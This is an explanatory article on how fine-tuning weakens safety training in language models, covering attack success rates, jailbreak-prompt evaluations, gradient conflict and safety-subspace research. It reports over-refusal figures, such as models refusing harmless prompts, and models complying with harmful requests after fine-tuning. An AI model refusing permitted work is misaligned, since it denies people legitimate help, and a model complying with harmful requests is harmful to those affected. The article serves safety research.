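# Improving safety and helpfulness together when fine-tuning language models

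## What fine-tuning changes, and how safety and usefulness are measured

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general chat model to summarise consultations. Most of the chat models that people fine-tune have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Fine-tuning tends to weaken this safety training, so the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests as it gets better at its job, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Many methods now try to limit that loss, and a few aim to make the model both safer and better at the job than it was before fine-tuning.

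### Safety training and refusals

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set these by training the model on a very large body of text, then adjust them to make it helpful and safe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a widely used family of open models, describes a typical process. Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, some to ordinary requests and some to harmful ones. It then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Both stages included borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful, to keep the model from refusing too much.

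Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often with a one-line apology. OpenAI has since moved towards less blunt responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training behind GPT-5, in which an answer to a safety-related prompt gets the reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe, or by pointing the user to something else useful. Most research on fine-tuning still treats refusal of harmful requests as the behaviour to protect.

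### The task update

The *original model* is the safety-trained model before anyone fine-tunes it on a new task. Call its weights $\theta$. Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts $x_i$ with target answers $y_i$ and looks for a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes those answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

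The *task update* is the change $\Delta\theta$, whether from a single training step or from all steps combined. *Plain fine-tuning* means training on this objective without any added safety measure. If the data are harmless, no term in the sum involves a request for malware, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model's reply to such a request, and that reply can change.

Training finds the update in small steps, and each step follows a gradient. The gradient of a score is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the score rises as that weight increases; together the entries point in the direction of steepest rise. Now take a safety score $S(\theta)$, for instance the average safety of the model's replies to a set of harmful prompts. Its gradient is the *safety gradient*, and it yields a forecast of what a small update will do to safety:

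$$S(\theta + \Delta\theta) - S(\theta) \approx \langle \nabla S(\theta),\ \Delta\theta \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model had only two weights and a safety gradient of $(2, -1)$. An update of $(0.1, 0.3)$ gives $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, a predicted drop in safety, while $(0.3, 0.1)$ gives $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, a predicted gain. The prediction becomes less accurate as the update gets larger.

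Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which much of the work on safe fine-tuning uses. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, a rank of 32 means training 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adding $\Delta W$ to $W_0$ after training lets the model run as fast as before. Keeping $\Delta W$ separate from the original weights also suits safety work, because it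 contains the whole task update for that matrix, and researchers can inspect it or remove parts of it.

Deciding which pieces to cut usually involves singular value decomposition. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row, and each with a non-negative weight, its singular value, that gives the size of the piece. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 4 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

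The singular values are 4 and 2, and the inner product of the two pieces is zero, so neither contains any of the other. Dropping the smaller piece leaves a matrix whose entries are all 2. This matrix has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of a single row. It keeps 16 of the original's 20 units of squared size, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. Truncating a safety gradient in the same way keeps the few directions along which the safety score changes most. A *safety subspace* is a small set of directions thought to carry most of a model's safety behaviour.

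### Scoring the task

*Utility* is the model's measured performance on the task that fine-tuning targets. When each test item has one right answer, the measure is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. For example, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) use a short script to extract the final answer from each reply and compare it with the answer key.

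Summaries have no single right answer, so researchers compare them with a reference summary, often using ROUGE-L. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It is twice the length of that sequence divided by the combined length of the texts. If the reference reads "Anna will meet Tom at six" and the model writes "Anna sees Tom at six", the shared sequence has four words, the texts have six and five, and the score is $2 \times 4 / (6 + 5)$, or about 73%. "Sees" earns no credit, although it means nearly the same as "will meet". Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use ROUGE-L for dialogue summaries and accuracy for news classification, school mathematics and science questions to evaluate *ASCENT*, a method that recalibrates safety repeatedly during fine-tuning.

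Utility is narrower than *helpfulness*, which is how well a model serves legitimate requests in general. For example, fine-tuning can make a model excellent at sorting headlines but worse at other tasks.

### Scoring safety

A safety test starts from a list of harmful prompts. The tester collects the model's reply to each and passes it to a second language model, the judge, which labels the reply safe or unsafe. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of unsafe replies over the prompt set $H$:

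$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge labels the reply to } x \text{ unsafe}\right]$$

Lower is safer. Despite the name, the prompts need not contain any trick, and many are plain requests.

Some judges give a grade instead of a label. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance). It reported the average grade as a harmfulness score and the share of 5s as a harmfulness rate. The ASCENT experiments use the same scale with GPT-4o as judge but also count a 4 as a successful attack, which is a stricter test of the model. Some judges detect whether the model complied and others whether the text is harmful, so a cautious, general answer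 to a dangerous question can fail with one kind and pass with the other. Judges also make mistakes, particularly on incoherent replies.

The choice of prompts can matter just as much. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, the benchmark of Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Qi, Wang and colleagues measured 24.0% for the same model on 200 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. An ASR is informative only when compared with another from the same prompts and the same judge.

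### Why refusals need a test of their own

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. So any method that makes a model refuse more will look like a safety gain when tested only on harmful prompts, even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Tests should therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

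*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a standard test of whether models refuse safe requests. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about building a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it.

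Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them ($r = -0.032$), so one rate can't be inferred from the other. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe replies to 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%), while the Indian model Airavata had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%).

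For a given model, though, a crude safety measure often reduces helpfulness. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts and replies, cut violations in English by 86% in the company's own tests but roughly doubled false refusals. Better-designed training can avoid some of this loss. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on safety examples that give the reasons for declining, but leave out the refusal sentence itself, made models more responsive to harmless prompts that look harmful, with comparable safety on jailbreak tests.

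### The finding of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues used their 330 instructions to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over harmless, widely used datasets, and kept the system prompt the same before and after so that only the training could explain a difference. After training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After training on Dolly, a similar collection, the rates were 23.9% and 12.1%. Training Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. Every combination they tried made the model less safe. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or that training for helpfulness may conflict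 with harmlessness.

Alpaca has no standard test score of its own, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out, so it is hard to weigh the lost safety against any gain on a task.

Newer models show the same weakness, but how much depends heavily on the training method. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the ASR was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000, when the MMLU score was still 65.3%. This last result is arguably more worrying, because a developer who checked only general ability would have noticed little wrong.

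### Three standards of success

When a paper claims that its method keeps a model safe, the claim may rest on any of three comparisons:

1. The method loses less safety than plain fine-tuning does.
2. The fine-tuned model is no less safe than the original model.
3. The fine-tuned model is safer than the original model and also better at the task. This is *joint improvement*.

The ASCENT experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, show how much these can differ. SafeLoRA, in the table, is an earlier method that corrects the LoRA update after training.

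| Llama-3.1-8B on AG News | Accuracy | ASR | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% | 24.0% | (starting point) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.0% | 39.0% | none |
| SafeLoRA | 94.2% | 33.5% | less safety lost than under plain fine-tuning |
| ASCENT | 95.0% | 2.5% | all three |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 15.4 points and ASR by 15 points. Of the 200 harmful prompts, the original model complied with 48, the plainly fine-tuned one with 78 and the SafeLoRA one with 67. SafeLoRA reduced the damage, but its model still complied with 19 more harmful prompts than the original. Small gaps deserve little weight because the test sets are small. The accuracy figures come from 500 test items, so 94.0% and 94.2% differ by a single story, and an ASR of 24% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about three points.

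The right comparison depends on what a company would otherwise do. If it would fine-tune anyway, the baseline is plain fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA is progress. If it could as easily deploy the original model with a good prompt, a method that only reduces the loss of safety may not be worth using. A method can also preserve safety without improving it. On the same task with Google's Gemma-3-12B, a method called GuardSpace raised accuracy from 85.4% to 93.4% and left the ASR at the original 37.0%.

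Fine-tuning can improve safety and utility together only if the original model has room to improve on both. Llama-2-7b-Chat began the Alpaca test of 2023 with a harmfulness rate of 0.3%, or one prompt in 330, so no method could have made it measurably safer on that test. A claim of joint improvement also needs the over-refusal check, because the ASR column above would look just as good if ASCENT had made the model refuse more of everything. The 200 prompts used to calculate ASR leave out the benchmark's 100 benign ones. A joint improvement over the original model is possible only if that model lies off the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models for which neither safety nor utility can rise without the other falling. Utility clearly has room to rise, because the original model has had no training on the task. Whether the same change to the weights can also raise safety depends on which directions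 of change improve each score.

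## Conflicting gradients and the search for a safety subspace

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning makes a model less safe is *gradient conflict*, which means that the direction that improves the task fastest has a negative inner product with the safety gradient. Each small step in that direction therefore makes the model less safe, whereas it would make the model safer if the inner product were positive.

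Harmless data can produce a conflict, and the arithmetic of a single layer shows how. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a training answer, the gradient of $W$ is a column times a row, $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ lists how the layer's outputs should change to make that token more probable. For one token of a task answer and one token of a refusal, the inner product of the two gradients is

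$$\langle \delta_T x_T^\top,\ \delta_S x_S^\top \rangle = (\delta_T \cdot \delta_S)\,(x_T \cdot x_S)$$

So two examples conflict in a layer when its inputs are similar but the desired changes in its output are opposed. Suppose fine-tuning on the task data trains a model to begin its answers to how-to questions with "1.", but safety training taught it to begin its replies to harmful how-to questions with "Sorry". The inputs may be similar because both prompts are how-to questions, but the examples require different first tokens. If the inputs were orthogonal, the product would be zero, and a small training step on either example would not affect the other.

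*SafeGrad* (2025) argues that conflicting gradients cause the loss of safety when the task data include harmful examples. Other work has looked for this conflict in the gradients of ordinary tasks.

### How concentrated safety gradients are

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared safety gradients with task gradients in safety-trained models. They found that safety gradients have low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while task gradients spread over many more. The two sets of directions were often negatively correlated, which is called gradient conflict. They also found that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. These findings suggest that removing a few directions from each task step, as their method SPF does, should protect safety and leave plenty of other directions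 for learning the task.

A companion paper with the same first author gives figures for the low rank. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took the gradient for a short refusal, such as a polite "no" to a question about bypassing security checks, and applied singular value decomposition to it in every layer. They then calculated how much of the gradient's squared size the $k$ largest singular values hold:

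$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

The top 20 singular values held 86% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 singular values, so 20 is about 0.5% of them.

To see whether one example can stand in for many, they compared its main directions $U$ with the main directions $\bar{U}$ of the average gradient over a larger safety set, drawn from 256 harmful instructions with refusals:

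$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar{U} \rVert_F^2}{\min(\mathrm{rank}\,U,\ \mathrm{rank}\,\bar{U})}$$

This overlap is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller set lies inside the larger. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across three generic refusals and four models.

Some of this concentration comes from the arithmetic above. Each token contributes one column times one row, so the gradient from a 30-token example has rank 30 at most, whatever the example is about. Refusals also tend to resemble one another, and similar texts give similar gradients. A fair test therefore has to measure task gradients in the same way, as Guo and colleagues did. They used 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions to calculate the Fisher matrix, which averages the product of each example's gradient with its own transpose. Its eigenvalues give the mean squared size of the gradients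 along each eigenvector.

The strongest direction accounted for 49.1% of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for safety and 27.1% for the science questions. The five strongest together accounted for 65.7% for safety and 51.6% for science. By a common rule for counting the directions that matter, safety had 8 and the science task had 11. Safety gradients are more concentrated, but in this comparison the task gradients were fairly concentrated too.

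### Testing for a safety subspace

A gradient describes the model at one point in training, so its low rank doesn't show that safety occupies a fixed and separate part of the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that stronger idea in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They started from the base model, which is the model before any instruction or safety training, and subtracted its weights from those of the released chat model. They decomposed the difference into singular directions and kept the $k$ largest, $U_k$, as the candidate safety subspace. Any later task update then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

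$$\Delta\theta = P_k\,\Delta\theta + (I - P_k)\,\Delta\theta, \qquad P_k = U_k U_k^\top$$

If the subspace were specific to safety, the part of a fine-tuning update inside it should matter a great deal when a model learns to be harmful and very little when it learns mathematics.

They fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and added it back to the chat model. They measured useful learning by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and harmful learning by GPT-4o-mini's average grade, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, for answers to a standard list of harmful prompts. As a control, they repeated everything with the same number of random directions, which preserved about the same share of the update's squared size. The table gives the results when they kept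 a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Accuracy, original → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm grade, original → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
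| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The top directions usually accounted for more of both the gain in accuracy and the rise in harm than random directions did. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, they accounted for 43% of the full gain in accuracy and 46% of the full rise in harm, compared with 21% and 19% for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect, good or bad.

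That reading fits the two smallest models best. In the other three, the top directions seem to matter more for harm than for mathematics. In Llama-2 7B, for example, they accounted for 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 10% for random directions, but 40% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 30%. The accuracy gains are small and rounded to the nearest point, so this is only weak evidence that the subspace might be somewhat specific to safety.

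A more realistic test did not support this hint. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting update. As they removed more directions, harm and accuracy fell together in all five models. In Llama-2 7B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm grade from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions left, accuracy was 25% or 26% and the harm grade was between 2.09 and 2.15, whether they used the alignment directions or random ones. Harm fell by a larger share than accuracy in this model, but random directions did just as well, so the benefit came from shrinking the update, not from identifying directions tied to safety.

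They also compared the updates using essentially the same overlap measure as Zhang and colleagues. If a safety subspace existed, training that instils safety and training that destroys it should both act there, so their updates should overlap the most, but they never did. For the released chat models, the mathematics update overlapped most with the harmful update. For models that had received only safety training, it overlapped most with the safety update. All these overlaps were larger than chance would produce.

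Several checks support the result. The pattern was the same for a model that learned safety through direct preference optimisation, and no single layer tested separated safety from learning. MMLU scores stayed flat throughout, so a general loss of ability can't explain the changes in harm. The models' internal activations showed a similar pattern, as those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics prompts.

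### Do the two sets of findings contradict each other?

The finding that useful training and safety training use the same directions is mostly compatible, geometrically, with the idea that their gradients often conflict. Gradients can conflict only if they share directions, because perpendicular gradients have an inner product of zero, so one would expect this overlap if conflict were common. The overlap measure also ignores sign, so two updates that push the same weights in exactly opposite directions score the maximum of 1.

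The two groups also measured different objects. A safety gradient describes how to change the current weights to make refusals more likely. The difference between a base model and a chat model reflects all the training in between, including learning to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so its largest directions may have little to do with safety. The models with safety training alone are a better test, but a base model trained on safe answers still has to learn how to answer questions. The scale also differs, since Zhang and colleagues describe about 20 directions per matrix, whereas a quarter of the directions in a Llama-2 7B matrix is 1,024.

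The main disagreement is about how much a defence can achieve. Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that any projection-based method can reduce harm without a comparable loss of utility, while Zhang and colleagues report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original safety and keeps task performance. The timing of the correction may explain much of this difference. A filter that blocks some directions at every training step still lets later steps learn the task through the others. Removing those directions after training deletes whatever the model had learned along them. The negative results therefore count most against methods such as SafeLoRA, which take a fixed subspace from a weight difference and apply it after training. SafeLoRA only partly repaired the damage on AG News.

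Researchers disagree about whether the difference in weights between safe and unsafe models is informative. *AsFT* reports that moving the weights along this difference largely preserves safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly destroys safety. This is difficult to reconcile with the finding that harmful training does more damage when confined to the alignment directions than when confined to random ones, although a single direction may behave differently from a subspace of hundreds.

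Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggest that part of the problem is the choice of coordinates. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B while freezing the individual weights that mattered most for safety, then scored it on direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, where lower scores are safer. The average score was 53.8 with plain fine-tuning, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen, and still 18.4 with 50% frozen. Much of the safety behaviour must therefore depend on weights that looked less important.

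They then rewrote each weight matrix as $\widetilde{W} = WU$, where the columns of $U$ are the main directions of the layer's inputs when the model processes harmful prompts and refusals. Each number in $\widetilde{W}$ combines many of the original weights. Freezing the most safety-sensitive 10% of the new numbers gave a score of 14.7, better than freezing half of the original weights. The right basis can therefore concentrate safety in fewer numbers, though the result is some way short of a clean separation. It shows that less safety was lost than under plain fine-tuning, which is the weakest of the three standards.

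### Which examples do the damage

If conflict causes the loss of safety, some training examples should do more harm than others, and removing them should help. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched harmless datasets for the examples that the model processes most like harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 of these, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which no content filter would flag. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-Tuning on Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* also traces much of the damage to outliers in harmless data.

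Removing such examples reduces the loss, but *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which proposes a way to find and remove them, acknowledges that filtering the data can't fully prevent it.

The data used for safety training may also matter. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, hypothesised that safety training wears off faster when its examples resemble the new task. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from Llama-2 base models, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of refusals. For each task, they ranked 7,774 safety examples by the similarity of their internal representations to those of the task examples. They trained one version of the model on the 5,000 most similar examples, another on the 5,000 least similar and a third on a random 5,000. They then fine-tuned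 each version on the task and measured the share of unsafe replies.

| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in every row. The largest gap, 10.3 points, overstates the effect because the 13B models were not equally safe before fine-tuning. Averaged over the tasks, those with similar safety data started at 16.7% unsafe replies and those with dissimilar data at 10.3%. The 7B models started almost level, at 7.0% and 6.7%, and ended only three to five points apart. With just 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worst on Alpaca for both model sizes, which is not what we would expect if safety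 simply depended on similarity.

The amount of safety data made a bigger difference. For the 7B model and dialogue summaries, going from 1,000 random safety examples to all 7,774 lowered the share of unsafe replies from 48.7% to 29.7%. Similarity probably does play a part, since the single-layer formula suggests that one example's update affects another more strongly when their inputs are more alike. But the effect also depends on how well the desired changes in output agree, which input similarity doesn't measure.

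### Safety loss without conflicting samples

Guo and colleagues argue that conflicting samples are sufficient but not necessary to break safety. To show this, they ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradient from openly harmful training data, and took the 100 that matched least. They selected a second set with the outlier method. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set, and did the same with two versions of the model that had received extra safety training, one on 256 refusals and the other on about 10,000. The original model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2%, and the other two had 0%.

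| Starting model | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict examples (gradient ranking) | 100 low-conflict examples (outlier method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples helped in five of the six comparisons and made things worse in the sixth. For the first model, gradient ranking prevented about a third of the rise in ASR. But even in the best result, the model complied with more than half of the harmful prompts. The authors conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost, and that general drift in the weights is enough to cause most of that loss.

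This is strong evidence against the idea that a few bad examples are to blame, but weaker evidence against gradient conflict in general. The ranking is relative, so the lowest 100 examples may still conflict with safety to some degree. It also uses resemblance to harmful training as a proxy for opposition to the safety gradient, and it ranks the examples only once, although their gradients change during training. Conflict could appear after the first few steps, perhaps because of curvature, which a first-order forecast leaves out.

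The training method also matters. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples led to an ASR between 0.1% and 24.5%, depending on the model. Differences in training method may be why He and colleagues found random examples fairly safe and Guo and colleagues did not. When training is strong enough that any 100 examples break refusals, careful selection makes less difference.

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative to the conflict explanation, in which safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs this connection near the output but leaves the recognition intact. In the last layer, the safety score's sensitivity to its most sensitive weight direction rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. When they decoded the fine-tuned model's intermediate states into words, the refusal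 signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up higher.

In another experiment, they copied the final layer's activation from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The result is less decisive than it sounds, because the model does almost no further computation between that activation and the choice of the first word, so we should expect a figure near 100%.

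The ease of repair is better evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise dialogues, then cut its ASR from 30.9% to 0% by training it on a single refusal. Its summary score stayed at 71.3%. A model that had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests would be unlikely to regain it from one example. But one example could teach a model to refuse more often in general, and testing only on harmful prompts can't rule this out.

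## When a single update can improve both safety and usefulness

Unless the task gradient and the safety gradient point in exactly opposite directions, some small change to the weights raises both scores. When the gradients conflict, the step that improves the task fastest makes the model less safe, but other steps can still improve the task more slowly without reducing safety.

### A direction that raises both scores

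Let $T(\theta)$ be a task score, such as the log-probability of the correct answers, with gradient $g_T$, and let $g_S$ be the safety gradient. Suppose neither is zero. Dividing each by its length gives two unit vectors, $u_T$ and $u_S$, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Now take a small step of size $\eta$ along their sum, $d = u_T + u_S$. Its inner product with each unit vector is the same:

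$$\langle u_T, d\rangle = \langle u_S, d\rangle = 1 + \cos\varphi$$

The predicted changes in the two scores are therefore

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,(1+\cos\varphi), \qquad \Delta S \approx \eta\,\lVert g_S\rVert\,(1+\cos\varphi)$$

Both predicted gains are positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions ($\cos\varphi = -1$). For smooth scores, the prediction error shrinks with the square of the step size, while the gains shrink only in proportion to it, so a small enough step improves both safety and usefulness.

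In optimisation generally, a single update can improve more than one objective. In *Follow the bisector*, Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues (2020) train neural networks on several losses at once using the direction that bisects the angle between the gradients. Scaling the gradients to unit length keeps the longer one from dominating. For example, if the angle is 120° and the task gradient is three times as long as the safety gradient, a step along their unscaled sum makes the model less safe.

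The argument applies only to scores that change smoothly with the weights. Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are calculated by counting answers, so they jump when an answer's grade changes. Researchers therefore take gradients of smooth substitutes, such as the log-probability of a refusal, but improving a substitute may not improve accuracy or ASR.

Measured task and safety gradients are far from opposite. *SafeGrad* reports a cosine of 0.02 between them when the task data are harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples are harmful and −0.16 when all of them are. Noise in gradients estimated from small batches pulls the measured cosine towards zero, so the true conflict may be stronger, but −0.16 is a long way from −1, the cosine of exactly opposite gradients.

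### What conflict costs

Suppose a model has only two weights, with task gradient $(1, 0)$ and safety gradient $(-0.5, 0.866)$. Both have length 1 and the angle between them is 120°, so the cosine is −0.5. A plain training step follows the task gradient. A filtered step first removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

$$g_T - \frac{\langle g_T, g_S\rangle}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}\,g_S = (1, 0) + 0.5\,(-0.5,\ 0.866) = (0.75,\ 0.433)$$

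Adding half of the safety gradient to the filtered step gives $(0.5, 0.866)$, which is also the sum of the two unit gradients.

| Step | Direction | Change in utility | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conflicting part removed | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half the safety gradient added | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Safety and utility scores can both rise, but utility rises half as fast as under plain training. Filtering alone reduces that speed by a quarter, partly because the filtered step is shorter. If the filtered step were rescaled to length 1, it would raise utility by 0.87.

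The angle $\varphi$ between the two gradients determines how much of the possible gain in one score is lost by accounting for the other. For steps of length 1, the largest utility gain that leaves safety unchanged is $\sin\varphi$ when the gradients conflict, and a step along the bisector raises each score by $\cos(\varphi/2)$. The next table gives both gains as a share of the best possible gain in one score alone.

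| Cosine between gradients | Utility gain with safety held level | Gain in each score along the bisector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| −0.90 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| −0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method that removes the conflicting part from each objective's gradient and adds the results. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, proves that this combined step improves both objectives to first order unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues note that progress could be slow when the cosine between the gradients stays near −1, though they did not see this in their experiments.

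At the strongest conflict SafeGrad measured, keeping safety constant would slow task learning by only about 1%. On harmless data, where the cosine was slightly positive, plain fine-tuning should have made the model a little safer. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety a lot, so a first-order forecast at one point must miss much of what happens over a full training run.

### Where a strict trade-off begins

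A model on the Pareto frontier can't gain in one score without losing in the other. Its two gradients therefore have no common direction of improvement, which means that some weighted average of them is zero:

$$\alpha\, g_T + (1-\alpha)\, g_S = 0 \quad \text{for some } 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If a model is on the frontier, where neither safety nor helpfulness can improve without the other getting worse, the gradients of the two objectives are exactly opposed or at least one of them is zero. Optimisation researchers call a model that meets this condition *Pareto stationary*. If the original model's gradients are non-zero and not exactly opposed, it isn't on the frontier yet, and a small enough update can improve both safety and helpfulness.

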